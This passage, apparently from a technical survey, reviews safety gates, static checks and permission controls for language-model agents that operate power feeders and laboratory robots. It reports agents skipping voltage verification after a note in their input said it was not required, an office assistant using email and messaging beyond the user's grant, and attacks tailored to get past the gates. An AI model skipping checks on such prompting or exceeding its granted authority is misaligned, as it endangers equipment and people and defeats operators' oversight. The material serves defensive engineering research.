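Suppose a language model decides whether a reagent is toxic, and the workflow sends only toxic ones to the technician for approval. Agentproof's search considers both answers possible, so it reports a path that skips the approval. A developer may dismiss this as a false alarm because harmless reagents don't need approval. Agentproof lets users suppress alarms for individual steps, but if the developer suppresses this one, safety depends on the model never mistaking a toxic reagent for a harmless one.

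Researchers handle model output in two opposite ways. AgentVerify, described in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), assumes the language model might give any answer. *Lean4Agent* (2026) assumes that a model step can produce the result its contract describes if it starts under the right conditions. This assumption lets researchers check whether each step of a long workflow would receive what it needs, but the conclusion no longer holds if the model writes something wrong.

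For hazardous steps, it is safer to assume the model could give any answer and change the workflow until the check no longer raises an alarm. The laboratory could keep the toxic reagent in a separate dispenser that only an approved path can reach. If the model mislabels the reagent, the run uses the ordinary dispenser, which doesn't contain it.

### When the graph is wrong or changes

A static check can give the wrong result if the graph it examines is inaccurate. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies human steps by looking for words such as "human" in their names. It may therefore classify a step called "technician_approval" as a language model and raise a false alarm. The opposite mistake is worse, because Agentproof could count a language model step called "human_readable_summary" as an approval and miss a path that no person approves.

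The extraction made no errors in 27 test cases, except on human steps, but these cases used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks. Xavier and colleagues suggest more reliable methods, such as having developers explicitly label human steps. Comparing the graph with traces of real runs would also help, since the graph is wrong if it lacks a transition that appears in a trace.

The graph must also include every tool that a step can reach. If the code behind Plan can call the dispenser without declaring it, the search won't find that route. The dispenser itself should therefore refuse commands that don't come from the Dispense step.

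Some frameworks let agents add steps or edges during a run, and the earlier result doesn't cover the new graph. The search is fast enough to repeat after every change, but it has to start from the run's current state. Suppose the chemist moves Approve from after the stock check to before it. Every run that starts on the new graph gets an approval. Tonight's run, however, has already reached the stock check without one, and the new graph leads from there straight to the dispenser. A search from Start would miss this violation, but a search from the current pair, (Stock check, N), would find it. The orchestrator also has to run only the exact version of the graph that passed.

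Agents that make their plans during the run are harder to check. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), most realistic deployments work this way, and static analysis can't verify such plans. This limit applies to checks made before deployment, but if the agent writes out a complete plan before acting on it, software can check the plan at that point.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes a system in which a planning model writes the workflow in a restricted language, and software validates it and derives a separate program for each agent. A computer-checked proof shows that these programs never deadlock, provided that every loop ends. By default, the planner may only arrange actions from a fixed list in a sequence, without branches or loops.

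A plan can be free of deadlock and still be unsafe. In the paper's introductory example, a human reviewer and the agent that carries out the plan can work at the same time, so the agent may finish before the reviewer does. The workflow can't deadlock, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the plan before it runs. Bollig and colleagues show that their method preserves the order "approval before action" if the workflow states it. When a model wrote the plan, a separate check has to confirm that the plan includes this order.

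Some agents don't write a plan and instead choose each action after seeing the result of the last. For these, engineers can fix an outer graph and let the agent choose freely inside it. On the feeder, the agent could read measurements and run studies in any order, but it could reach the solar plants only by going from Propose through the runtime gate to Apply. A static check on those few steps can show that no new export cap takes effect without passing the gate, whatever the agent decides to study.

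Research on using such guarantees for infrastructure is at an early stage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) suggests that formal methods could provide "guaranteed boundaries" on AI systems, and asks participants which designs withstand AI failures. On the feeder, the guarantee would cover only the route a new cap takes, not the accuracy of the gate's measurements or network model.

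## Checking each action against a model of the physical system

A static check can show that every new export cap has to pass the runtime gate, but not whether a particular cap is safe at noon on a cloudy day. That depends on the state of the feeder at that moment, so the gate has to work it out each time the agent proposes a cap.

### From a proposal to a decision

Suppose the agent proposes to raise the cap of plant 3 by 2 MW until 12:10. The gate first checks the format. It accepts only a few kinds of command, each with fixed fields, so it rejects "raise plant 3 as far as seems sensible". Next it checks whether this agent is allowed to change this plant by this much at this time.

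The gate then applies the change to a copy of the digital twin and calculates the voltages that would follow. A real gate solves the full power-flow equations, but a rough version fits on one line. Let $R$ be the resistance of the line between the substation and the plant, and $\Delta P$ the extra power, both in per unit. If 10 MW counts as 1 pu, then 2 MW is 0.2 pu, and the voltage at the plant rises by about

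$$\Delta V \approx R\,\Delta P = 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.010 \text{ pu}.$$

If the voltage starts at 1.035 pu, the predicted voltage stays below the limit of 1.05 pu and the gate sends the command to the plant's controller. If it starts at 1.042 pu, the predicted voltage exceeds the limit and the gate blocks the command. The old cap stays in force, and the operator receives the request and the limit it would have broken. A permission check can't replace this prediction, because the same 2 MW may be safe at 9 a.m. and unsafe at noon.

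### Simplex controllers and shields

Control engineers had a similar arrangement long before language models. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", as Crenshaw (2008) recounts. For example, a fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a short checker checks that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again, so the final result is correct whatever the fast program does.

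In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally runs the equipment. A decision module monitors it and hands control to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Engineers have used Simplex in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars, according to *S3A* (2012). In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a predefined roll and pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

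The decision module has to switch to the backup before the system reaches a limit, while the backup can still prevent a violation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore separates admissible states, which satisfy every limit now, from recoverable states, where the backup can keep the system within the limits from then on. In the overnight synthesis, 84 °C is admissible but not recoverable, because the heater has to switch off by 79 °C to keep the mixture within its 85 °C limit.

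The module also needs a margin for what happens between its checks. If the temperature can rise by 0.5 °C a minute and the module checks every two minutes, it has to switch the heater off at

$$79 - 0.5 \times 2 = 78\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

Engineers usually prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during the run can replace this proof. In one case study, the method prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them occasionally issued unsafe commands.

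A shield does a similar job for a controller that learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes software that builds a shield automatically from rules in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, which makes the idea attractive for language models too. But a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. According to the paper, this is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state. A gate for an agent also needs such a model.

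### Permissions when agents delegate

The permission check becomes harder when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, describes how a task can lose its original limits in these handoffs. An orchestrator summarises the user's request, and a second agent receives part of the summary and calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can confirm which software is calling, but not whether anyone authorised the action.

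The usual remedy is to let permissions shrink at each handover but never grow. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states the rule for a parent delegation $p$ and a child delegation $c$:

$$\text{Perm}(c) \subseteq \text{Perm}(p), \qquad \text{Scope}(c) \subseteq \text{Scope}(p),$$

$$B(c) \le B_{\text{remaining}}(p), \qquad t_{\text{end}}(c) \le t_{\text{end}}(p).$$

The child may take only actions the parent may take, on equipment the parent may act on, within the parent's remaining budget $B$, and for no longer than the parent may. When several children work at once, their combined budgets must also fit within the parent's. On the feeder, the budget could be an allowed rise in voltage. If the operator gives the orchestrator 0.010 pu until 12:30, the orchestrator can give one agent 0.006 pu and another 0.004 pu. It can't give each agent 0.010 pu, because two separately checked releases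 could then together raise the voltage to 1.055 pu.

Shrinking permissions also limits what an agent can gain by asking an agent with more permissions for help. Under the rule in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a chain of agents has only the permissions that all its members share. The gate therefore has to check every agent in the chain, because the last agent's credentials don't show that an agent with fewer permissions made the request.

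An operator may also withdraw a permission while several agents are working under it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the withdrawal must then interrupt them mid-task. For high-risk actions, *The Agent Operating System* recommends short-lived permissions that the system checks online.

*MasDrift* (2026) describes two ways to store the limits. One design compiles them from the user's original request and stores them centrally, outside the agents' messages. The other passes a narrowed policy along with each handover. The central record suits hazardous equipment better, because a handover note that turns "must" into "maybe" can't change it.

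A workflow can go beyond its task even when it has the right permissions. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant with access to a calendar, email and messages. Its user only wants to know which meeting times are free. The assistant reads the calendar, searches her email for background and sends someone a message about rescheduling. The platform allows each call, but the user authorised only the calendar lookup.

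Their checker, RAC, starts from the authority that the user granted for the task and narrows it after each accepted step. Let $B$ be the set of resources the workflow may still use, and let $C(e)$ be the set that may follow from step $e$. RAC accepts $e$ only if its resources lie within $B$, and then updates

$$B \leftarrow B \cap C(e).$$

RAC treats actions and purposes in the same way, and checks whether the task allows delegation, to whom and through how many agents. After the calendar step, the agent's remaining authority covers working out free times but not reading email, so RAC blocks the email search. The agent can't widen its authority by describing the search as part of scheduling, because RAC takes the facts it needs from the controlling software's own records. A blocked call leaves nothing that could be used to justify a later one.

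The researchers built 1,248 test workflows, of which 1,008 contained a step that a checker should block. RAC missed none of these, while the best simpler method, which combined a list of permitted tools with a record of the resources already used, missed 509. But the researchers wrote the test cases from the same specification as RAC, so the perfect score mostly shows that RAC follows its specification. A language model then planned 300 workflows without seeing the rules. On the cases with a clear right answer, RAC blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it reached (92.8%), compared with 68.8% for the best simpler method. Most of the steps RAC missed relied on earlier notes whose origin the recorded workflow didn't fully show.

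RAC does not check or narrow the original grant, even if it is too broad. The prototype also blocks any step that draws on two separate earlier steps, even when the user authorised both. On the feeder, it would reject a proposal that combined a voltage study with a separate weather forecast, so an operator would have to define how authority from two sources combines.

An attacker may also take over an agent that holds valid permissions. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes linking a security incident at either end of a delegation to the workflow it affects.

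### TwinGridShield's rule and guarantee

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a gate that predicts the effect of a grid command before releasing it. It accepts four kinds of command: changing a generator's output, opening a line or transformer, disconnecting some load, and doing nothing. Let $x$ be the current state of the network, $a$ the proposed command, $\hat f(x,a)$ the predicted state and $S$ the set of permitted states. The release rule is

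$$G(x,a) = \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is well formed}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat f(x,a) \in S].$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false, and the gate releases the command only if $G = 1$. A state belongs to $S$ if the network stays connected, no line or transformer exceeds its rating, the generators stay within their limits, and the disconnected load stays within a set limit. When the gate rejects a command, it reports which limits the command would have broken.

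The rule has no term for permission, which Rafy leaves to a separate access-control system. The feeder's gate would need a third bracket for permission, because an unauthorized agent may send a physically harmless command.

Rafy proves that no released command takes the network outside $S$, under three assumptions:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
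3. The prediction is exact for every quantity that $S$ limits.

Engineers can test for a route around the gate by trying to reach the equipment from the agent's account. They can't make the model's predictions exact, so how well the gate works depends on how accurate the model is.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Rafy tested the gate on a computer model of a standard network with 14 buses, five generators and 20 branches (lines and transformers). A random source, rather than a language model, stood in for an agent under attack. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time, so the 421 unsafe proposals it made in 500 trials don't show how often a real agent would make one.

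| What stood between the proposal and the network | Unsafe commands carried out in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 421 |
| Format check only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check caught nothing because every dangerous command was well formed. The text filter caught blatant attacks but missed disguised ones, whereas the gate's check doesn't depend on why an agent proposed a command.

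Rafy used the same model, measurements and limits to label commands as unsafe and to check them, so a gate that works as designed has to agree with the labels. The zero therefore shows only that the program contains no obvious mistake.

A second experiment made the true network differ from the gate's model. In one version, the actual load at each bus differed at random from the value given to the gate. In the other, every line and transformer had a lower capacity than in the gate's model. The percentages are the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate released.

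| Size of the error | Loads wrong by up to this much | True ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong ratings were more harmful than wrong loads because the ratings all erred in the same direction, while the random errors in load partly cancelled out. This matters in practice because an overhead line can carry less power on a hot, still day than on a cold, windy one. If the gate uses a rating of 100 MW for a line that can carry only 80 MW, it will release a command with a predicted flow of 90 MW, which overloads the line by 10 MW.

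If the gate always subtracted 20% from its ratings, it would reject this command. It would also reject a flow of 90 MW on a day when the line really could carry 100 MW. In Rafy's experiments, the gate never rejected a safe command at any level of error, so there was room to make it stricter. The network's operator chooses how much useful power to give up for a lower risk.

The experiments also leave out voltage, which matters most on the feeder. Rafy used a simplified power-flow calculation that covers only active power, so this version of the gate couldn't enforce a voltage limit of 1.05 pu. The ratings were artificial too. The median check took 0.18 milliseconds, which suggests there is time for a slower, more complete calculation when a new cap can wait several seconds.

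A gate doesn't make the agent better at finding a safe command. Rojas and colleagues tested an agent that used a trusted solver and a verification step to repair grid problems after equipment failures. The agent cut the total number of limit violations by 52.3% but fully repaired only 17 of 39 cases, and the other 22 still needed an engineer.

### Gates in laboratories

*Safe-SDL* adds to its operating limits a rule for how fast the laboratory may approach them. Control engineers call this a control barrier function. For the reactor, let $h = 85 - T$ be the distance to the temperature limit. The rule requires

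$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{dT}{dt} \le \gamma\,(85 - T).$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ per minute, the mixture is allowed to warm by at most 2 °C a minute at 65 °C, 0.5 °C a minute at 80 °C and not at all at 85 °C. If the agent asks for 1.5 °C a minute at 80 °C, the controller can substitute the closest permitted command, 0.5 °C a minute, instead of refusing the request. This works only while the controls have enough influence on the temperature. If the reaction itself warms the mixture by 1 °C a minute and the reactor has no cooling, switching off the heater can't bring the rate down to 0.5 °C a minute.

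For single commands, such as adding a catalyst, *Safe-SDL* borrows a procedure from databases. Software records the request, locks the equipment, reads the sensors and simulates the whole operation. It carries out the command only if the simulation stays within the limits, and then confirms the result. The lock stops a second agent from changing the reactor between the check and the action.

In the paper's example, an agent proposes to add all the catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike of 300 °C, so the software rejects the command and suggests a slower addition. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. One case can't show how often such a simulation catches a dangerous command.

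In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on real equipment: a robot arm with a camera, an electronic balance and a water-quality meter. Before the arm moves, the gate checks that the call is well formed, that the action fits the progress of the experiment, and that the action is physically possible in the current state. For example, the arm can't pick up the pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. If the gate refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and plans again.

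The task was to bring a solution to pH 5. The gate blocked fewer proposals from agents that could use notes from earlier experiments. The number fell from 15 to 2 with the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 2 to 0 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 1 to 0 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These counts measure the quality of the agents' proposals, not how many unsafe actions the gate let through. Mixing mild solutions is also much safer than the overnight synthesis. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people wrote the safety rules by hand, so the gate may not detect new kinds of failure.

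In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues at Google (2026) describe VERID, a digital twin that checks commands for a commercial liquid-handling robot. VERID tracks the position of each item and the volume in each container. Before the robot moves, VERID copies the current state and runs the commands on the copy. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so VERID rejected the move and the agent switched to seven tips.

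### What a gate can predict on a grid and in a reaction

Engineers know the equations that govern power flow, and those equations don't change, so a gate's errors mostly come from the numbers it puts into them, such as loads, ratings and switch positions. Moving a robot arm or a volume of liquid is similarly predictable. After practice, Wang and colleagues' robot poured within 0.2 g of the target in 41 of 43 trials.

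With a new reaction, the chemist may not know how fast it runs or what else it produces. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions about the heat until experiments have measured it. One such assumption is that all the reagent reacts at once and no heat escapes. If $n$ moles of reagent each release heat $Q$ into a mixture of mass $m$ and heat capacity $c$, the temperature rises by

$$\Delta T = \frac{nQ}{mc}.$$

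Suppose the robot is about to add 0.5 moles of a reagent that releases 100 kJ per mole to 0.5 kg of a mixture that takes 2 kJ per kilogram to warm by 1 °C. The reaction could warm the mixture by 50 °C, from 80 °C to 130 °C, which is over the limit, so the gate blocks the addition. One twentieth of the reagent could warm it by only 2.5 °C, to 82.5 °C, which is within the limit. The robot can then continue in small portions, as long as each one has reacted and the mixture has cooled before it adds the next. The calculation depends on $Q$ but not on the speed of the reaction. A side reaction can release more heat than the chemist expected, so the actual rise could exceed the calculated one.

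The current state is also harder to know in chemistry. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that produced both the intended compound and an unwanted one with the same mass. The instrument identified molecules by mass, so it couldn't distinguish the two. The system continued as if the step had succeeded and ended up with a complex mixture. Any prediction made after that step would have started from the wrong chemicals.

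### What a one-step check misses

A gate that checks each command separately can miss a large change made in small steps. If only releases above 1 MW need a person's approval, an agent can add 4 MW in an hour without approval by making five releases of 0.8 MW. The predicted voltage stays below 1.05 pu each time, but little margin remains for when the clouds clear. The gate therefore needs a limit on the total change over a period, as well as on each change.

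A sequence of individually safe actions can also lead to a dangerous state. Suppose three parallel lines each carry 80 MW and have a limit of 150 MW. If the agent opens one for maintenance, the other two carry 120 MW each, and a one-step check passes. But if a fault then disconnects another line, the last one has to carry 240 MW, which is 90 MW over its limit. To prevent this, the gate has to simulate the loss of each remaining line before it approves the switching. TwinGridShield's experiments covered single commands and excluded failures that spread from one line to the next.

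In the laboratory, the small portions of reagent can cause the same problem. If the robot adds them while the mixture is cold, they may hardly react. The gate approves all twenty additions, and it approves the later command to heat to 80 °C because that temperature is within the limit. The accumulated reagent then reacts all at once. A gate can prevent this only if it tracks how much reagent hasn't reacted yet.

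Predicting further ahead takes more computing time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews ways to decide when a Simplex system should switch. Some rules predict only one control period ahead, which keeps the calculation short. Others compute a proof of safety during the run, which allows the advanced controller more freedom, but the proof may not be ready in time. A longer simulation is practical before setting an export cap but may take too long for a command to a fast-moving robot.

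A check can't reveal an effect that its model leaves out, however far ahead it simulates. In one of Delley and colleagues' experiments, a robot diluted dyes step by step, and each step should have halved the concentration. Dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells, so each step diluted most of the dyes by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45 per step, ten steps would dilute a dye about 41 times instead of 1,024. VERID's volumes were correct, but it didn't model the settling.

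The switch from eight tips to seven also caused an error that the simulation didn't predict. The agent used seven tips to mix concentrated dye and kept the eighth dry. Dye clung to the inner walls of the seven wet tips and later washed into the samples, adding about 41% to the intended 12 microlitres. The eighth tip delivered the right amount but looked faulty because its readings were lower than the others'. The agent found the cause by repeating the test with the first tip dry instead of the eighth, and the first tip then gave the low reading.

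## Checks that do not rely on the agent's own evidence

A runtime gate gives little protection if it uses the same wrong measurement as the agent. Suppose the agent wants to raise an export cap on the feeder. The digital twin estimates a voltage of 1.030 pu near the plant and predicts a rise of 0.015 pu, so the agent and the gate both calculate

$$1.030 + 0.015 = 1.045 \text{ pu},$$

which is below the limit of 1.05 pu. But a customer's electricity meter nearby, which reports through a separate system, reads 1.038 pu. Starting from that reading gives

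$$1.038 + 0.015 = 1.053 \text{ pu},$$

and the gate should refuse. The agent and the gate agreed only because they had the same input, so their agreement doesn't show that the input was right. This is a common-cause failure, like that of the tank whose controller and trip share a sensor.

### Programs that fail together

Two checkers can fail together even without a shared sensor, because the people who write them make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a method in which several programmers write the same program separately and the system uses the output most of the programs agree on. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the same part of an anti-missile system from one specification, without discussing it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers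 ran it on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. Based on the paper's statistics, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults that the researchers first analysed all occurred at both universities, so they didn't come from one school's teaching.

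In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They varied the agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Taking the majority output of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of all the individual failures came from one bad program, which two good ones can outvote. Nearly a third of the groups of three still failed some tests, about 416 on average, mostly because at least two members shared a mistake.

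Independence is also hard to demonstrate by testing. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million cases. A million tests would probably show no joint failures at that rate, or even at a rate ten times higher. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Engineers therefore also have to examine what two checks share, such as sensors, records and methods.

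### A gate with its own measurements

Xia designed a gate for the feeder that obtains some of its evidence separately. Operators measure voltage at only a few points on a feeder. They calculate the rest from those measurements, load forecasts, network records and data from the solar plants, and the result is called a state estimate. The plants' data often arrive through suppliers' cloud services, which an attacker might control. Few other measurements cover the same quantities, so false data can shift the estimate without contradicting much else. Standard tests for bad data check for such contradictions, so their results hardly change.

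The new gate also reads customers' smart meters, which use a different channel. It follows three design rules, and the most important is to use each reading to recalculate whether the action is safe. If $y_j$ is the reading at meter $j$ and $\Delta \hat v_j$ the predicted rise there, the gate requires

$$y_j + \Delta \hat v_j \le 1.05 \text{ pu}$$

at every meter it selects. It would be weaker to check only that the meter roughly agrees with the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 1.033 pu and the meter reads 1.036 pu. The difference of 0.003 pu is within ordinary meter error, so a comparison raises no alarm. But with a rise of 0.015 pu, the estimate leads to 1.048 pu and the meter to 1.051 pu.

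The choice of meters and the predicted rise must also depend on quantities that false data can't easily change. If the gate read the meters where the estimated voltage was highest, an attacker could keep it from reading the meter at one house by lowering the estimate there. Xia's gate instead selects the four points where the release should raise the voltage most. It calculates the rise from the caps the operator has set, without using the plants' reported output.

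Errors in the network records affect the predicted voltage rise. The gate can test for these by applying part of the release first. If a quarter of the release should raise the voltage by 0.004 pu but the meter shows a rise of 0.008 pu, the full release would raise it about twice as much as predicted, so the gate refuses it. A constant meter error cancels out because the same meter takes the readings before and after the trial. The trial must also be safe, so the gate tries half the release only if the readings are far enough below the voltage limit, and otherwise a quarter.

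### How well the gate worked

Xia tested the gate on a simulated feeder with 123 buses and 26 solar systems. Unlike TwinGridShield's main test, this one used one computer model as the real grid and a separate one as the operator's twin. All 1,654 requests would have brought the voltage close to the limit, on one side or the other.

The table shows the share of unsafe requests each gate approved when an attacker controlled the solar plants' data, and the share of safe requests it refused when nothing was wrong.

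| Gate | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Twin, plus a second request to the solar plants for their voltages | 94% | 3% |
| Twin, plus a comparison of smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Twin, plus a recalculation from smart meters | 3.2% | 21% |
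| Twin, plus the recalculation and a partial release | 3.1% | 22% |

Margins worked badly because the simulated attacker knew how large they were. Asking the plants again only produced the same false values.

An engineer might prefer to feed the smart-meter readings into the state estimate, but the estimate then weighs them against the false data. In the experiments, the readings typically corrected only 16% of the error. On the example feeder, that would move the estimate from 1.030 to about 1.031 pu, and the gate would approve the release at 1.046 pu. When Xia tuned the two methods to refuse similar shares of safe requests, the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests with this method and 8% with the recalculation. Giving less weight to the plants' data closed most of the gap, but the operator has to know in advance which data to distrust.

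The 22% refusal rate applies to a difficult set of requests, since every safe request ended within 1% of the limit. The recalculation refused 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it.

Xia then tailored attacks to each gate and found a weakness in the first version of the new one. That version predicted the rise from the plants' reported output, so false data could make the prediction too low, and the gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the operator's own caps. Attacks tailored to the corrected gate still got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the gate that used the same meters in its estimate. Most of the resulting violations were small. But the attacker chose from a fixed set of methods, so a more inventive attacker might get more than 20% through.

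Errors in the network records led both gates to approve unsafe requests even without an attacker. A feeder has three phases (separate conductors), and the records may list a solar plant on the wrong one. With this error, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the new one 12%. The smart meters were less useful here because the utility uses the same records to identify each meter's phase. A meter can therefore be independent of the solar plants' data but not of the network records.

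### Agents that can check for themselves

In November 2026, Xia gave three Claude models the state estimate, the twin's predictions and access to the smart meters, with no gate to stop them. A simple script that accepted the estimate carried out every unsafe request when the plants' data were false. The agents read the smart meters in 89% to 100% of runs and caused no voltage violations in 174 unsafe requests, although Xia had expected them to fail as the script did.

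A note in the request data that verification wasn't required led two of the three models to approve unsafe requests. Haiku 5.5 approved two without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after twelve readings, none of them where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus 5.5 approved none. Records with the wrong phase led to five violations in 69 unsafe requests across the three models. There were seven when the prompt included the rules for checking, but the difference is too small to mean much.

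Xia's gate removed seven of the eight violations when applied to the decisions the agents had made without it. The agents had also been cautious with safe requests, releasing only 68% to 76% of the available power, compared with 96% for the simple script followed by the gate.

In another experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku did so in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making the gate's approval compulsory didn't reduce their violations, because nearly all of these came from proposals that the gate had wrongly approved. But a script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, though it then released no power.

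These results support giving agents access to independent measurements as well as enforcing the gate, since one sentence in an agent's input can change whether it checks. All the models came from one company, and the attackers didn't adapt to the agents' checks, so the absence of violations under false data may not hold for other models or for attackers who adapt.

### Independent evidence in the laboratory

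In a self-driving laboratory, a failed step can look like a success. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a monitor for liquid-handling robots, points out that a run can fail without an error message and leave corrupted data that later experiments build on. Repeating the measurement may not help. Suppose a thermometer reads 2 °C too low, and each reading also has a random error of about 1 °C. If $b$ is the constant error, $\sigma$ the random one and $n$ the number of readings, the typical error of the average is

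$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

One thermometer reading has a typical error of 2.24 °C, and averaging 100 readings reduces it only to 2.00 °C. A reactor that seems to be at 84 °C is really at 86 °C, above the limit for the overnight synthesis, and the agent can't discover this by rereading the same thermometer.

Chemists already use several checks that depend on different things, including blanks, which contain everything except the substance under test, and calibration standards, which are samples whose true value is known.

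| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replicates on the same instrument | Random variation | A constant error in the instrument |
| Blank | Contamination and background signal | An error that grows with the amount of substance |
| Calibration standard | An instrument that reads too high or too low | A substance in the real sample that interferes with the measurement |
| Second instrument that works on a different principle | Ambiguities in the first method | A mix-up before either measurement |

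A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, shows why a second method matters. In 2023, its team reported that it had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. Software had identified the products from X-ray diffraction, the pattern in which a crystal scatters X-rays. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the published results for these materials and two more made with human help. They found the automated analysis unreliable and concluded that none of the materials was new.

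Leeman and colleagues also found that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The database that supplied the targets contained only versions in which each element has its own positions. X-ray diffraction may not distinguish the two versions if the elements have similar numbers of electrons, so a pattern that matches the target doesn't prove that the robot made it. They recommend testing whether known materials fit the pattern equally well, and using another technique when diffraction can't distinguish them.

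A-Lab's team later re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that this confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive from diffraction alone. They also explain that "new" meant new to the prediction system and not necessarily to science. Because the re-analysis uses the same data, it can correct the software's misreadings but can't resolve ambiguity in the patterns themselves, so it doesn't settle the whole disagreement with Leeman and colleagues.

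A second instrument doesn't help either if the software files the result under the wrong sample. *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery* (Liang and Liu, 2026) simulated this with existing data on fluorescent proteins and electronic materials, swapping results between samples to make a poor group of candidates look good. Every value was a genuine measurement, so checks on the range or distribution of the values found nothing. A model trained on part of these records could also predict the rest accurately, because both parts contained the same mix-up.

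In the protein simulation, the software ran 36 to 47 of its 500 experiments on the poor group, compared with about three under random selection. In the materials simulation, it ran 41 to 50 of 250 on the poor group, compared with about six. The same number of random exchanges had almost no effect, so a few errors in one direction, such as a whole plate of samples shifted by one row, can matter more than many scattered ones. New measurements eventually exposed the poor group, but only after the software had used some of its experiments. Re-measuring a few samples from their original labelled vials could reveal the mix-up earlier, if the labels are right.

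### A second language model as reviewer

Having one language model review another's work is cheap, but the two may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

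Suppose an author model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a reviewer approves an answer only if it would have given the same one. If the reviewer is also wrong 10% of the time but independently, it approves about

$$10 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.3$$

wrong answers. If it instead fails on half of the questions that the author got wrong, and chooses the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it approves $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 3$. The reviewer's errors do about nine times as much damage when they overlap with the author's.

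Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right, but the vote didn't always select the correct answer.

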